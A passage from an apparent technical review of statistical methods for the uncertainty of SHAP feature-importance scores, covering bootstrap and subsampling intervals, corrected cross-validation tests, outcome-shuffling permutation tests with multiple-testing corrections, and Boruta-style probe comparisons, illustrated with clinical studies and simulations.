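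Keeping the trained model and resampling only the explained patients takes less compute than retraining. In the running example with $b_2=0.15$, the useless feature has a score of 0.12. Resampling the 100 explained patients gives an interval from about 0.10 to 0.14, while refitting the regression on each bootstrap sample gives one from about 0.008 to 0.28. Explaining more patients would narrow the first interval, but the width of the second depends on the number of patients in the training data.

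The two intervals estimate different quantities. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, an R package for feature importance, distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learner (a training procedure applied to samples of a given size), and in the population. Resampling the explained patients gives an interval for importance to the fitted model, and retraining gives one for importance to the learner. The useless feature's true score for the learner is the average of 0.064, so even a perfect interval for it would exclude zero.

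Neuhof and Benjamini also separated the uncertainty due to training from the uncertainty due to the choice of records to explain. They explained the same 600 records each time they retrained their random forests, so the uncertainty in the ranks came from training alone.

### Why "the interval excludes zero" is not a test

Mean absolute SHAP cannot be negative, so its percentile interval stays above zero unless the model drops the feature in some of the runs. The table compares the intervals for one feature's coefficient and score in the running example.

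| Estimated coefficient | 95% interval for the coefficient | 95% interval for mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.0025 to 0.18 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 0.008 to 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.40 |

In the first row, the interval for the score excludes zero even though the data contain no sign of an effect. The true population score of $X_2$ is zero, so the 95% interval never contains the true value.

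Widening the interval a little would not solve the problem. The bootstrap assumes that bootstrap scores scatter around the original estimate as the estimate scatters around the truth. For a useless feature, the estimate always lies above the truth, because the truth is zero and the score cannot be negative, but bootstrap scores fall on both sides of an estimate of 0.12. Adding patients does not help, because the estimated coefficient and its standard error shrink together.

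Fang and Santos (2014) proved a general version of this result in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*. If an estimate is approximately normal, the standard bootstrap gives valid large-sample intervals for a function of it exactly when the function is differentiable at the true value. The absolute value is not differentiable at zero, and their first example of a bootstrap failure is the absolute value of a mean. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no method existed for valid confidence intervals on the population's mean absolute SHAP.

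Resampling also adds a second error to each coefficient, the same size as the error from the original study, so the coefficient's variance around the truth doubles. For $X_2$, the average score over bootstrap runs is about 0.090, compared with 0.064 for a single fit. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2014) showed that an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, run on a bootstrap sample, rejects a true null hypothesis 17% of the time.

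### Repairs

Fang and Santos bootstrap the coefficient, for which the bootstrap analogy holds, and separately work out how the absolute value behaves near the estimate. To test whether the coefficient is zero, this means subtracting the original estimate from each bootstrap coefficient before taking the absolute value. With $b_2=0.15$, about 13% of the resulting absolute values are at least 0.15, which matches the ordinary p-value of 0.13.

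A boosted tree model has no coefficient to recenter, but an analyst can store a signed summary instead, such as the slope of a feature's SHAP values against the feature itself. In the running example, this slope is exactly $b_2$, and its interval can include zero. The slope would miss a U-shaped effect, such as when both low and high values of a laboratory test raise the risk.

Importance scores that measure prediction error can also be negative. *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) computes bootstrap intervals for one such score, a variant of SAGE, which divides a model's reduction in prediction error among its features by Shapley's formula. On simulated data, the interval for a feature with a true SHAP value of zero ran from −0.031 to 0.004. But the intervals for two features that affected the outcome through an interaction also included zero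 (−0.034 to 0.14 and −0.047 to 0.037). The fitted model had badly underestimated their influence, which the bootstrap could not detect.

Another repair is to add a column of pure noise and record, in every run, the feature's score minus the noise column's score. This difference can be negative, so zero is no longer at the edge of its range. In the running example, when the feature is useless, the 95% interval for the difference lies wholly above zero in only about 0.06% of studies, far below the intended 2.5%. This conservatism reduces power. The method detects a feature with a true coefficient of 0.3 in about 28% of studies, compared with 85% for the ordinary test.

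Subsampling draws fewer than $n$ patients without replacement. De Bin, Janitza and colleagues (2014) write in *Subsampling versus bootstrapping in resampling-based model selection for multivariable regression* that theory supports it even in some cases where the bootstrap fails. When the true score is at the zero boundary, however, the subsamples must be a small fraction of the data, and 20 patients out of 100 are rarely enough to train a flexible model. A valid interval uses the differences between the subsample scores and the full-data score, rescaled for the smaller sample. The raw percentiles of the subsample scores don't give a valid interval because those scores are positive too.

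### Duplicated records and flexible models

A linear regression treats a duplicated patient as one patient with extra weight, which does little harm. Duplicates cause more trouble when a flexible model is tuned by cross-validation, which divides the records into folds, trains on all but one, and measures the error on the remaining test fold. When a bootstrap sample is split into ten folds, about 59% of the records in a test fold have a copy in the training folds, so a model that memorizes patients appears to predict well.

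*Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* (Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 1000 simulated records. It compares a badly overfitted random forest with a logistic regression of the correct form, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In a bootstrap sample, ten-fold cross-validation gave the forest 64.8% and the correct model 56.9%. In a subsample of 632 records without duplicates, the forest scored 55.1% and the correct model 56.1%. When the analysis included cross-validation, confidence intervals for a treatment effect based on bootstrap samples contained the true value too rarely, and more bootstrap runs made this worse. Intervals based on subsamples contained it reasonably close to 95% of the time.

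Janitza and colleagues found the same problem in boosting, which builds a model in many small steps. With 100 patients and 200 to 5000 features, cross-validation inside bootstrap samples chose considerably more steps than it did on the original data. The excess disappeared when they kept all copies of a patient in the same fold. Analysts who bootstrap XGBoost or a similar model should also keep copies together, or fix the settings in advance, in which case the intervals leave out the uncertainty from tuning.

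Duplicates also raise the importance of some features more than others. In simulations from *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, forests favored features with many categories even when no feature was informative. Only one of the two software functions tested removed this bias, and only with subsampling. In a clinical dataset, bootstrapping could thus favor a 12-category diagnosis code over a yes/no symptom when neither is informative.

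### Repeated cross-validation

Many studies get their repeated SHAP scores from cross-validation instead. Five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, for example, give 50 models and 50 scores per feature. A t-test that treats these scores as independent is wrong because the same patients appear in many of the training sets. Within a round, any two training sets share eight ninths of their records, so the models have similar errors and the spread of the scores understates the uncertainty of their average.

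In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio proposed the corrected resampled t-test, which adds a term for the overlap. If $d_1,\dots,d_J$ are the results of $J$ runs, with average $\bar d$ and variance $s^2$, then

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac1J+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2}} .$$

The ordinary t-test has only $1/J$ in the bracket. With five rounds of ten folds, $1/J$ is 0.02 and the corrected test adds 1/9, so the standard error grows by a factor of 2.6. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, the correction reduces $t$ from 4.42 to 1.73 and raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091. Extra rounds shrink $1/J$ but don't change the added term, which is sensible because they bring no new patients.

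The correction is an approximation. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) gives the algebra for one round of $K$ folds. If the fold results have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the observed variance $s^2$ averages $(1-r)\sigma^2$, but the true variance of the mean is $\{1+(K-1)r\}\sigma^2/K$. With ten folds, the corrected variance is exactly right when $r=0.1$. If $r$ is 0.3, the true variance is 2.5 times the corrected one, and if $r$ is zero, the corrected variance is about twice the true one. One round of folds isn't enough to estimate $r$. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no variance estimate for cross-validation is unbiased in all situations, a result cited in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026).

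For SHAP, the test makes sense when $d_i$ can be negative, for instance when it is the difference between two features' scores. Burk and colleagues apply it to the loss in prediction accuracy when the model loses a feature's information, and their package warns users who run fewer than ten bootstrap or subsampling iterations. Mean absolute SHAP cannot be negative, so applying the test to it brings back the zero boundary problem. With five rounds of ten folds in the running example, the corrected $t$ for the useless feature is about 8 if $b_2=0.15$, and still above 3 if $b_2=0$.

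### An early clinical use

Huang and Huang (2023), in *Increasing transparency in machine learning through bootstrap simulation and shapely additive explanations*, resampled 10,000 times from a dataset of 918 patients, 508 of whom had heart disease. Each run split the patients at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the procedure was repeated subsampling, although they call it a bootstrap.

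They compared four types of model and chose XGBoost. Its AUC had a median of 0.87 and ranged from 0.771 to 0.947 depending on the split, so a paper that reported a single split could have made the model look much better or worse. For each predictor, they collected the distribution of gain, which is the share of the model's improvement in fit that comes from tree splits on that feature. The median gain was 0.334 for angina, 0.240 for cholesterol and 0.020 for the resting electrocardiogram. They used SHAP only for plots, which they compared with clinical knowledge, so the 10,000 runs don't measure the uncertainty of the SHAP scores.

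Gain, like mean absolute SHAP, cannot be negative. The lowest gain for the electrocardiogram in 10,000 runs was 0.003, so even the full range excludes zero. The spread is also too narrow to serve as a confidence interval, because each training set contains 70% of the same 918 patients. For estimates that behave like averages, Ohlendorff and colleagues multiply the spread by $\sqrt{m/(n-m)}$, where $m$ is the subsample size and $n$ is the full sample size. This factor is 1.53 for a 70% subsample.

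### Precision and stability

Bootstrap runs can show how precise an estimate is, meaning how far it is likely to be from its target, and an interval is the natural way to report this. They can also show stability, which is more usefully reported as a selection frequency. Readers can easily mistake a high selection frequency for statistical significance.

Suppose an analyst fits a linear model to 40 independent proteins, all noise, with plenty of patients, and counts how often each protein ranks in the top ten over many bootstrap runs. The average frequency must be 25%, since ten of the 40 always make the list. But the largest estimated coefficient is typically about 2.4 standard errors from zero by chance. The bootstrap samples are drawn from the same data, so they tend to reproduce this deviation, and that protein reaches the top ten in about 77% of runs.

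De Bin and colleagues measured how often a model that selects its own features includes noise features. They took real data on 496 children, simulated 1000 sets of outcomes that depended on six of 25 features, and selected features by backward elimination at the 5% level. In bootstrap samples, the 19 noise features entered the models much more often than 5% of the time. In subsamples of 63.2% of the children, the one noise feature that was uncorrelated with the rest entered 5.8% of the time. On a real dataset of 411 brain-tumor patients, models from bootstrap samples contained 6.9 features on average, while models from subsamples contained 5.1 and were no less accurate. The 5.8% is an average over many simulated studies, so in any one study a noise feature can still be selected often by chance.

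A model can also become more stable without becoming more accurate. Matijevic and Yau trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreeing with models fitted to bootstrap samples. On data from about 41,000 heart-attack patients, the penalty cut the average distance between a prediction and the bootstrap median from 0.059 to 0.019, while the AUC hardly changed.

### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, combine size and stability in one ranking score. Their algorithm retrains the model on bootstrap samples and computes SHAP values for the out-of-bag patients. Tree models often give a patient a SHAP value of exactly zero, so the method describes $T_{ij}$, the SHAP value of feature $j$ for patient $i$, as a mixture:

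$$T_{ij}\sim w_{ij}\,\delta_0+(1-w_{ij})\,G_{ij}.$$

With probability $w_{ij}$ the value is zero, and otherwise it comes from a distribution $G_{ij}$. The feature's total is $U_j=\sum_i|T_{ij}|$, and the ranking score is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the proportion of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the non-zero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature ranks high if most runs use it, its total is large, and the total varies little.

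The RoSHAP score has no null hypothesis or cut-off. In the running example with a fixed set of 100 explained patients, $X_1$ scores about 800 and $X_2$, with $b_2=0.15$, scores about 20. This ranks them correctly, but a score of 20 doesn't show that $X_2$ is useless.

Xiang and colleagues also prove that $U_j$ approaches a normal distribution as the number of patients grows, which would let an analyst use about ten runs instead of 1000. The proof assumes that different patients' SHAP values are independent, that whether a value is zero is unrelated to how large the nonzero values are, and that no small group of patients dominates the variance. The first assumption is hard to defend because all the SHAP values in a run come from one model. In the running example, the true standard deviation of the total is about eight times what the formula based on independence gives, and the distribution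 for a useless feature stays skewed regardless of the number of patients. The ranking score doesn't use this formula because it takes $s_j$ directly from the runs.

The RoSHAP simulation trained XGBoost on 600 observations with 1000 features, ten of which were real predictors. With 1000 bootstrap runs, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12, and the lowest came 85th, behind 75 noise features. With ten runs, eight again ranked in the top 12, but the lowest came 317th. An ordinary SHAP analysis of a single split put real predictors in the first four places but gave the strongest predictor a score of zero. Retraining clearly helped, but it is unclear whether the RoSHAP formula did, because the simulation did not include a plain average of the bootstrap scores for comparison.

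Xiang and colleagues also analyzed the Golub dataset, which holds 7129 gene measurements for 72 leukemia patients. Models trained on three different splits of the data all classified the test patients perfectly, but their top genes differed. Over 500 bootstrap runs, most genes after the eighth contributed little or nothing. A few patients dominated the variance, so the condition for the normal approximation failed and they estimated the distributions directly from the runs. Models that used only the top 1 to 15 RoSHAP genes classified the patients well. This does not establish that each of those genes matters, and all 500 runs drew on the same 72 patients.

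## Shuffling the outcome to build a null distribution

A bootstrap interval shows how much a feature's score varies, but not how large a score a useless feature would get. To estimate this, an analyst can shuffle the outcomes among the patients and retrain the model. The features can no longer predict the outcome, so any SHAP scores come from chance. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution, the spread of scores each feature gets when no feature is related to the outcome.

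### The procedure

1. Run the whole analysis on the real data and store each feature's mean absolute SHAP.
2. Shuffle the outcome column across patients and leave the feature table as it is.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including feature selection, tuning and training, and compute SHAP again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ sets of null scores.
5. For each feature $j$, count the shuffles $b_j$ in which its null score was at least as large as its real score, and calculate

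$$p_j=\frac{b_j+1}{B+1}.$$

If 7 of 200 shuffles match or beat the real score, the p-value is 8/201, or 0.040.

The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real order of the outcomes is itself one of the possible orders. If no feature is related to the outcome, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the simpler fraction $b_j/B$ rejects too often. At the 5% level, its type I error rate is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.9% with 100. It can also equal zero, and a p-value of zero survives any correction for multiple testing. In the paper's example of 30,000 genes and 1000 shuffles, about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if no gene is related to the outcome.

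As with the bootstrap, each rerun has to include any feature screening. Suppose a team screens 7000 genes, all noise, and keeps the one most strongly associated with the outcome. By chance, that association is typically about four standard errors from zero. If the team then shuffles the outcome for that gene alone, hardly any shuffle produces such a strong association, and the gene gets the smallest possible p-value. If the team repeats the screening after every shuffle, the gene selected each time also has an association about four standard errors from zero, so the original association is unremarkable by comparison.

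### From random forests to SHAP

The method is older than SHAP. Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, used it to correct the bias of random forests toward features with many categories. Shuffling the outcome works because a feature with an inflated score on the real outcome also gets inflated scores on the shuffled ones. In their simulations, informative features got significant p-values and uninformative ones did not.

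shapicant, a Python package, applies the idea to SHAP. It averages each feature's positive and negative SHAP values separately, and the feature has to beat its null scores on both averages. It can compute SHAP on patients held out of training, and it uses the p-value formula above. According to shapicant's *API Reference*, the default is 100 shuffles, and the package selects every feature with a p-value of at most 0.05. It does not correct for the number of features, so a panel of 40 noise proteins could yield about two false findings on average.

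Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024), in *LLpowershap*, object that shapicant relies on SHAP values of predictions, which do not reflect whether the predictions are right. A model that has memorized noise in its training records gives noise features sizable SHAP values. This is less of a problem for a shuffle test than for a plain ranking, because the models trained on shuffled outcomes also memorize noise, which raises the null scores.

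### The null hypothesis is that no feature matters

Shuffling the outcome removes its link to every feature at once, so it imposes the complete null. A researcher usually wants to know whether one feature matters when others do, which is a different question.

In the running example, the regression on the real data uses $X_1$ to explain half the variance of $Y$, and only the noise $\varepsilon$ blurs the estimate of $b_2$. After shuffling, $X_1$ explains nothing, so its contribution to $Y$ becomes extra noise. If the other features explain a proportion $R^2$ of the outcome's variance, then

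$$\text{SE}_{\text{shuffled}}=\frac{\text{SE}_{\text{real}}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}.$$

The table shows the effect for a useless feature and for one with a true coefficient of 0.3, with 100 patients and noise of variance 1. The middle row is the running example.

| Variance explained by other features | Standard error after shuffling | 95% threshold for the score | Type I error rate | Power for a coefficient of 0.3 |
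|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.156 | 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.6% | 57% |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.01% | 17% |

The ordinary test of the coefficient has a type I error rate of 5% and a power of 85% in all three rows. The shuffle test controls type I error here but has less power, and it loses more power as the other predictors get stronger. It would have difficulty detecting a new biomarker beside age and kidney function if those two already explained most of the outcome.

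The error rate isn't always this low. It can exceed 5% for a useless feature in at least three situations.

Correlated features are the most common case. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, and the analyst fits a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients and splits credit between correlated features. With 100 patients and a penalty of 50 times the sum of the squared coefficients, the coefficient of the useless $X_2$ averages about 0.25. Shuffling the outcome leaves no credit to split, and 95% of the $X_2$ coefficients in the shuffled data lie within about 0.17 of zero. As a result, $X_2$ is significant in roughly 90% of studies.

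Tuning can have a similar effect. The features can't predict a shuffled outcome, so cross-validation often selects a small model that ignores most of them. With the real outcome, it selects a larger model to fit the true predictors, and that model tends to pick up some noise features as well. If the shuffled models drop a given noise feature in 97% of runs, any nonzero score for that feature on the real data gets a p-value of about 0.03.

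A feature that changes only the spread of the outcome, like the blood-pressure marker earlier, can also raise the error rate. Suppose the outcome is pure noise with standard deviation $|x_2|$. The population null is true for $X_2$, but the shuffle test rejects in about a quarter of studies because shuffling spreads the noise evenly over all patients. These rejections are correct for the complete null, but they are false positives if the question is whether the average outcome depends on $X_2$.

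*Permutation tests for experimental data* calls simply reordering the outcome "generally indefensible" in a regression with other relevant predictors, and adds that no alternative is generally accepted. One alternative, which *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) credits to Hapfelmeier and Ulm, is to shuffle one feature and leave the outcome and the other features unchanged.

### Risk factors for severe COVID-19

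Wong, Xiang and colleagues (2021) applied outcome shuffling to SHAP in *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases*. They trained XGBoost models to predict hospitalization and death using 97 variables that the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers, had recorded years before the pandemic. They shuffled the outcome 500 times per model.

They also checked the p-values by simulation. They generated 100 datasets of 50,000 people with ten features, only one of which was related to the outcome. Each dataset had 976 controls per case, the same ratio as in their analysis of deaths in the whole population. They ran the full shuffling procedure on each dataset. For each of the nine unrelated features, fewer than 5% of the p-values were below 0.05. This is encouraging for very unbalanced outcomes, since each dataset had only about 51 cases, but the result may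 not hold in a study of 100 patients.

The p-values and SHAP scores often ranked variables differently. In a model with 27 variables that predicted death among infected people, body mass index had the fifth-highest score (0.034) but a p-value of 0.242. Cognitive impairment had a lower score (0.015) but a p-value of 0.006. In the 97-variable model of severe infection, atrial fibrillation had a score that rounded to 0.000 and a p-value of 0.028.

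Wong and colleagues noticed that the p-values favored yes/no traits, while SHAP scores favored continuous ones, and said they were unsure why. One likely reason is that trees trained on a shuffled outcome seldom split on an uncommon yes/no trait, because few patients have it and continuous variables offer many more places to split. The trait's null scores are then close to zero, so even a tiny score from the real outcome can exceed them. The resulting low p-value may reflect a real but small effect, or it may come from the tuning problem described above, if the model of the real outcome was larger than the models of the shuffled ones.

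### How many shuffles are enough

The smallest p-value the formula can give is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.002 with 500 shuffles. Seven of the ten highest-scoring variables in Wong and colleagues' model of severe infection had this p-value. Age scored 0.442 and pulse rate 0.048, but their p-values were identical, so the p-values can't be used to rank them.

The smallest possible p-value matters more after a correction for multiple testing. With 200 shuffles it is 1/201, or about 0.005. If a study tests 20 features at the 0.05 level, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, so no feature can pass, however strong it is. The study would need at least 399 shuffles, or 1,939 if it tested 97 features. The five shuffles in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) can show roughly how large noise scores are, but can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17.

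The minimum number of shuffles is also rarely enough. With 399 shuffles, a feature passes only if its real score exceeds all of its null scores. If one shuffle in 1000 would produce a score at least as large as the real one, the feature passes about 67% of the time. With 1999 shuffles, up to four null scores can equal or exceed the real one, and the feature passes about 95% of the time.

As a shortcut, Altmann and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the null scores and read the p-value from its tail. This can give p-values far below $1/(B+1)$, but they depend on the shape of the fitted tail, where there are few or no null scores to check the fit.

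The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer shuffles than Bonferroni when many features have small p-values. It keeps nine of the 97 variables for severe infection at a 5% false discovery rate, although at least 20 had p-values below 0.05.

### The maximum-statistic correction

The maximum-statistic correction avoids most of the cost. After each shuffle, the analyst stores only the largest score among all features. A feature's adjusted p-value is

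$$p_j^{\text{adj}}=\frac{\#\{\text{shuffles whose largest score}\ge \text{the real score of } j\}+1}{B+1}.$$

If no feature matters, the chance that any feature gets an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The number of features doesn't affect the smallest possible adjusted p-value, so 200 shuffles can give 0.005 with 20 features or with 7000.

In a setting like the running example but with no real predictor, the 95% threshold for the largest score among 20 independent useless features is about 0.24, compared with 0.156 for a single feature. Bonferroni gives almost the same threshold. When the scores rise and fall together, as they often do for related laboratory values, the maximum-statistic correction gives a lower threshold than Bonferroni.

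A threshold based on the largest null score in each shuffle works poorly if some features have much larger null scores than others. In *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain that the statistic should have a similar null distribution for every test, and that raw regression coefficients do not. Mean absolute SHAP has the same weakness. Suppose one useless feature has null scores three times as large as those of $X_2$, perhaps because it is a diagnosis code with many categories. That feature produces the largest score in most shuffles, and the threshold for $X_2$ rises from 0.156 to about 0.47. The analyst can prevent this by standardizing each feature's scores with the mean and standard deviation of its null scores before taking the maximum.

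The correction still relies on the complete null. When strong predictors are present, the thresholds can be too high or too low for the same reasons as before.

### Exchangeability and restricted shuffling

Shuffling is valid only if the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that rearranging them would not change their joint distribution if the null hypothesis were true. This assumption is usually reasonable under the complete null for unrelated patients from one clinic, each measured once, but several common study designs violate it.

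When a dataset has repeated measurements from the same people, the way the outcome is shuffled can change the result of the test. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, studied smartphone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, each with at least 100 recordings. They split the data by recording, so the same person's voice appeared in both the training and test sets. Then they shuffled the diagnoses by person, giving all of a person's recordings the same shuffled label. The models should have scored an AUC of about 0.5, but the null distribution centered on 0.95 because the models had learned to recognize people. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of this distribution, so there was little sign that the model had learned anything about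 the disease. If they had shuffled the recordings individually, the null distribution would have centered near 0.5, and the real AUC would have looked highly significant.

Relatives in the sample cause a similar problem in genetic studies. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* warns that ignoring the dependence between individuals when shuffling leads to invalid conclusions.

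Differences between hospitals also break exchangeability. Suppose a study combines two hospitals, and the one with sicker patients has a scanner that gives higher readings. The readings then correlate with severity across the combined data, even if they are unrelated to it within each hospital. Free shuffling removes this correlation from the null data, so the scanner readings look significant. Shuffling only within each hospital fixes this because it keeps the difference between hospitals in every shuffled dataset. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* shuffles within sites for one brain-imaging dataset and within gender for another. The null hypothesis then becomes that the images contain no information about the target once the site or gender is known.

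When a study matches each case with a control, the analyst swaps labels only within pairs. Eight pairs allow $2^8=256$ arrangements, so the p-value can't fall much below 1/256, or 0.004, no matter how many shuffles the analyst runs.

Shuffling within groups is difficult for a continuous confounder such as age, because few patients share the same value. The Freedman–Lane procedure handles this for linear models. The analyst fits a model without the feature of interest, shuffles its residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted outcomes), adds them to its predictions, and fits the full model to these new outcomes. In the running example, the reduced model contains only $X_1$, the residuals have a variance of about 1, and the threshold for $X_2$ returns to about 0.156. In simulations by Winkler and colleagues, this procedure was among the best for error control and power. *Modulatory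 effect of levodopa on the basal ganglia-cerebellum connectivity in Parkinson’s disease* uses it to adjust for age, gender and disease duration.

This procedure is harder to apply to SHAP. Adding a shuffled residual to a predicted risk does not give a yes/no outcome, so the procedure does not suit most diagnostic models. If a flexible reduced model overfits, its residuals are too small and the threshold is too low. Each feature also needs its own reduced model and shuffles, so 20 features with 399 shuffles each require 7980 reruns of the analysis.

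### Shuffles that test only the model's accuracy

Many studies shuffle the outcome but compare accuracy rather than SHAP scores. Andrade (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Predicts Parkinson's Disease Severity*, predicted a clinician's rating of movement problems in 28 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease, using 13 combinations of brain-scan measurements and clinical variables. For each combination, Andrade chose the best of four model types and shuffled the outcome 200 times, repeating the tuning and cross-validation each time. This took about 2000 model fits per shuffle, or 400,000 per p-value.

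The test statistic was $R^2$ on held-out patients. The best model used 347 features and had an $R^2$ of 0.454. None of its 200 shuffles did as well, so its p-value was 1/201. This is good evidence against the complete null, but it doesn't show which of the 347 features matter. Andrade computed SHAP from a separate model, refitted to all 28 people, and never compared the SHAP scores with scores from shuffled data, so the top-ranked brain regions have no p-values.

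In the accuracy tests, Andrade picked the model type by its held-out $R^2$ but reran only that type on the shuffled outcomes. To allow for this choice, each shuffle would have to run all four types and keep the best result. The omission matters most for the model with only clinical variables. It had an $R^2$ of 0.023, and the other three types scored below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average rating. Nine of its 200 shuffles did at least as well, for a p-value of 0.0498. One more would have raised it to 0.055. Andrade did not correct for the 13 tests, partly because 200 shuffles were too few. A Bonferroni correction would have required at least 259.

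Other recent studies also shuffle the outcome to test their models' performance rather than their SHAP values. *How much can music listening habits tell us about mental health?* refits its best models on 100 or 200 shuffled outcomes and reports SHAP separately. *What makes a scent trigger a memory?* selects features by SHAP and uses 100 shuffles to test the models' performance.

Andrade's 200 shuffled runs could also have tested the brain regions. Refitting the final model in each run and storing its largest standardized SHAP score would have added little computation and allowed adjusted p-values as low as 0.005 for any of the 347 features. But a sample of 28 people gives the test little power. If the features were independent, a single feature would need a correlation of roughly 0.66 with the ratings to reach an adjusted p-value of 0.05. The predictions of the best model, which used all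 347 features, had a correlation of 0.675 with the ratings.

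## Comparing features with added random features

Shuffling the outcome removes the signal of every feature at once. The alternative is to leave the outcome unchanged and add random columns, called probes, that are unrelated to it. The analyst trains the model on the real and random columns together and keeps the real features that score higher than the random ones.

The real predictors keep their signal, so the probes are tested under the same conditions as the real features. In the running example, a noise column's coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, the same as for the useless $X_2$. Shuffling the outcome gave a standard error of 0.14. These methods are weak in the next step, when they repeat the training many times and turn the comparisons into a p-value.

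### BorutaShap

Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, used shuffled copies of the real features, which they called shadows, to judge importance scores from random forests. The Python package *BorutaShap* (2020) keeps their procedure but uses SHAP values as the scores.

1. Copy every feature and shuffle each copy across patients.
2. Train a tree model on the real features and the copies together, and compute each column's mean absolute SHAP.
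3. Find the highest score among the copies. Every real feature that scores higher gets a win.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles, and compare each feature's number of wins with a win rate of 50% in a binomial test.
5. Confirm the features that win significantly more than half the rounds. Remove those that win significantly less than half, then continue until every feature has a decision or the run limit is reached.

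A feature that wins 15 of 20 rounds has a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, because a fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 20 tosses about 2% of the time. For hand calculations, the standard deviation of the number of wins in $N$ rounds is $\sqrt N/2$, or 2.2 for 20 rounds. *Development of a diagnostic predictive model for determining child stunting in Malawi*, a clinical study that used Boruta, gives the standard deviation as $0.25N$, which would be 5 for 20 rounds.

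If some features are still undecided at the run limit, the analyst can run more rounds or use what Kursa and Rudnicki call a rough fix. The rough fix compares each undecided feature's median score with the median score of the best copy, without a significance test.

*Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) applies a version of Boruta to blocks of related columns. Its null hypothesis is that a feature beats the best noise column only half the time, but a useless feature wins far less often than that. With 20 useless features and 20 shuffled copies, each feature has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all the copies, so on average it wins about 5% of rounds. The 50% null also describes repeated shuffles of one dataset, so testing it does not directly show whether the result holds for other patients.

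### More rounds do not add patients

Every round uses the same 100 patients and outcomes. Only the shuffled copies and the model's random seed change. If $X_2$ correlates with the outcome by chance in these patients, it has that advantage in every round.

Suppose we apply the procedure to the regression in the running example and $b_2=0.15$, which is 1.5 standard errors from zero. Then $X_2$ outscores any one copy in 87% of rounds and both copies in 75%. In 20 rounds it outscores both about 15 times, for a p-value of 0.02. In 100 rounds it does so about 75 times, for a p-value of about $3\times10^{-7}$. The p-value falls only because we ran more rounds on the same patients. The ordinary test of the coefficient gives a p-value of 0.13.

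The table shows how often the binomial test, at the one-sided 0.05 level, would declare $X_2$ significant across many studies.

| Rounds | Wins needed | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 16% |
| 100 | 59 | 24% |
| 1000 | 527 | 27% |
| Unlimited | More than half | 29% |

Kursa and Rudnicki write that repeating the shuffles is necessary for statistically valid results. Repetition keeps the results from depending on a single shuffle and a single forest, but they still depend on which sample was drawn.

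The analyst could get a better p-value from the same rounds by reporting the proportion in which a copy matches or beats the real feature, adding 1 to both counts as in the outcome-shuffling formula. This is the ordinary p-value, and with $b_2=0.15$ it is about 13% for $X_2$. More rounds would make it more precise instead of smaller. The binomial test instead treats the real feature's 87 wins in 100 rounds against one copy as evidence against a fair coin, and gives a p-value below $10^{-14}$.

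Testing on new people adds evidence for the features Boruta selects. In *Proteomic signatures of smoking and their associations with risk of incident diseases*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Boruta to choose 51 of 2917 blood proteins that distinguish current smokers from people who never smoked. The data came from a UK Biobank cohort of 43,914 people. A model with the 51 proteins had an AUC of 0.95 in UK participants held out of training and 0.91 in a separate Chinese cohort of 3977. These results support the panel as a whole but do not test each protein.

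### The best of many copies

A feature has to beat the best copy of any feature, which becomes harder as the number of features grows. This works against the effect of repeated rounds. If there are $m$ copies, the features are independent and there are many more patients than features, then with unlimited rounds a useless feature passes with probability

$$1-2^{-1/m}\approx\frac{0.69}{m}.$$

The power column below gives the chance of detecting a real feature whose true coefficient is three standard errors from zero. An ordinary test at the 5% level detects such a feature 85% of the time.

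| Copies | Type I error rate per feature | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 13% | 93% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 81% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 1000 | 0.07% | 35% |

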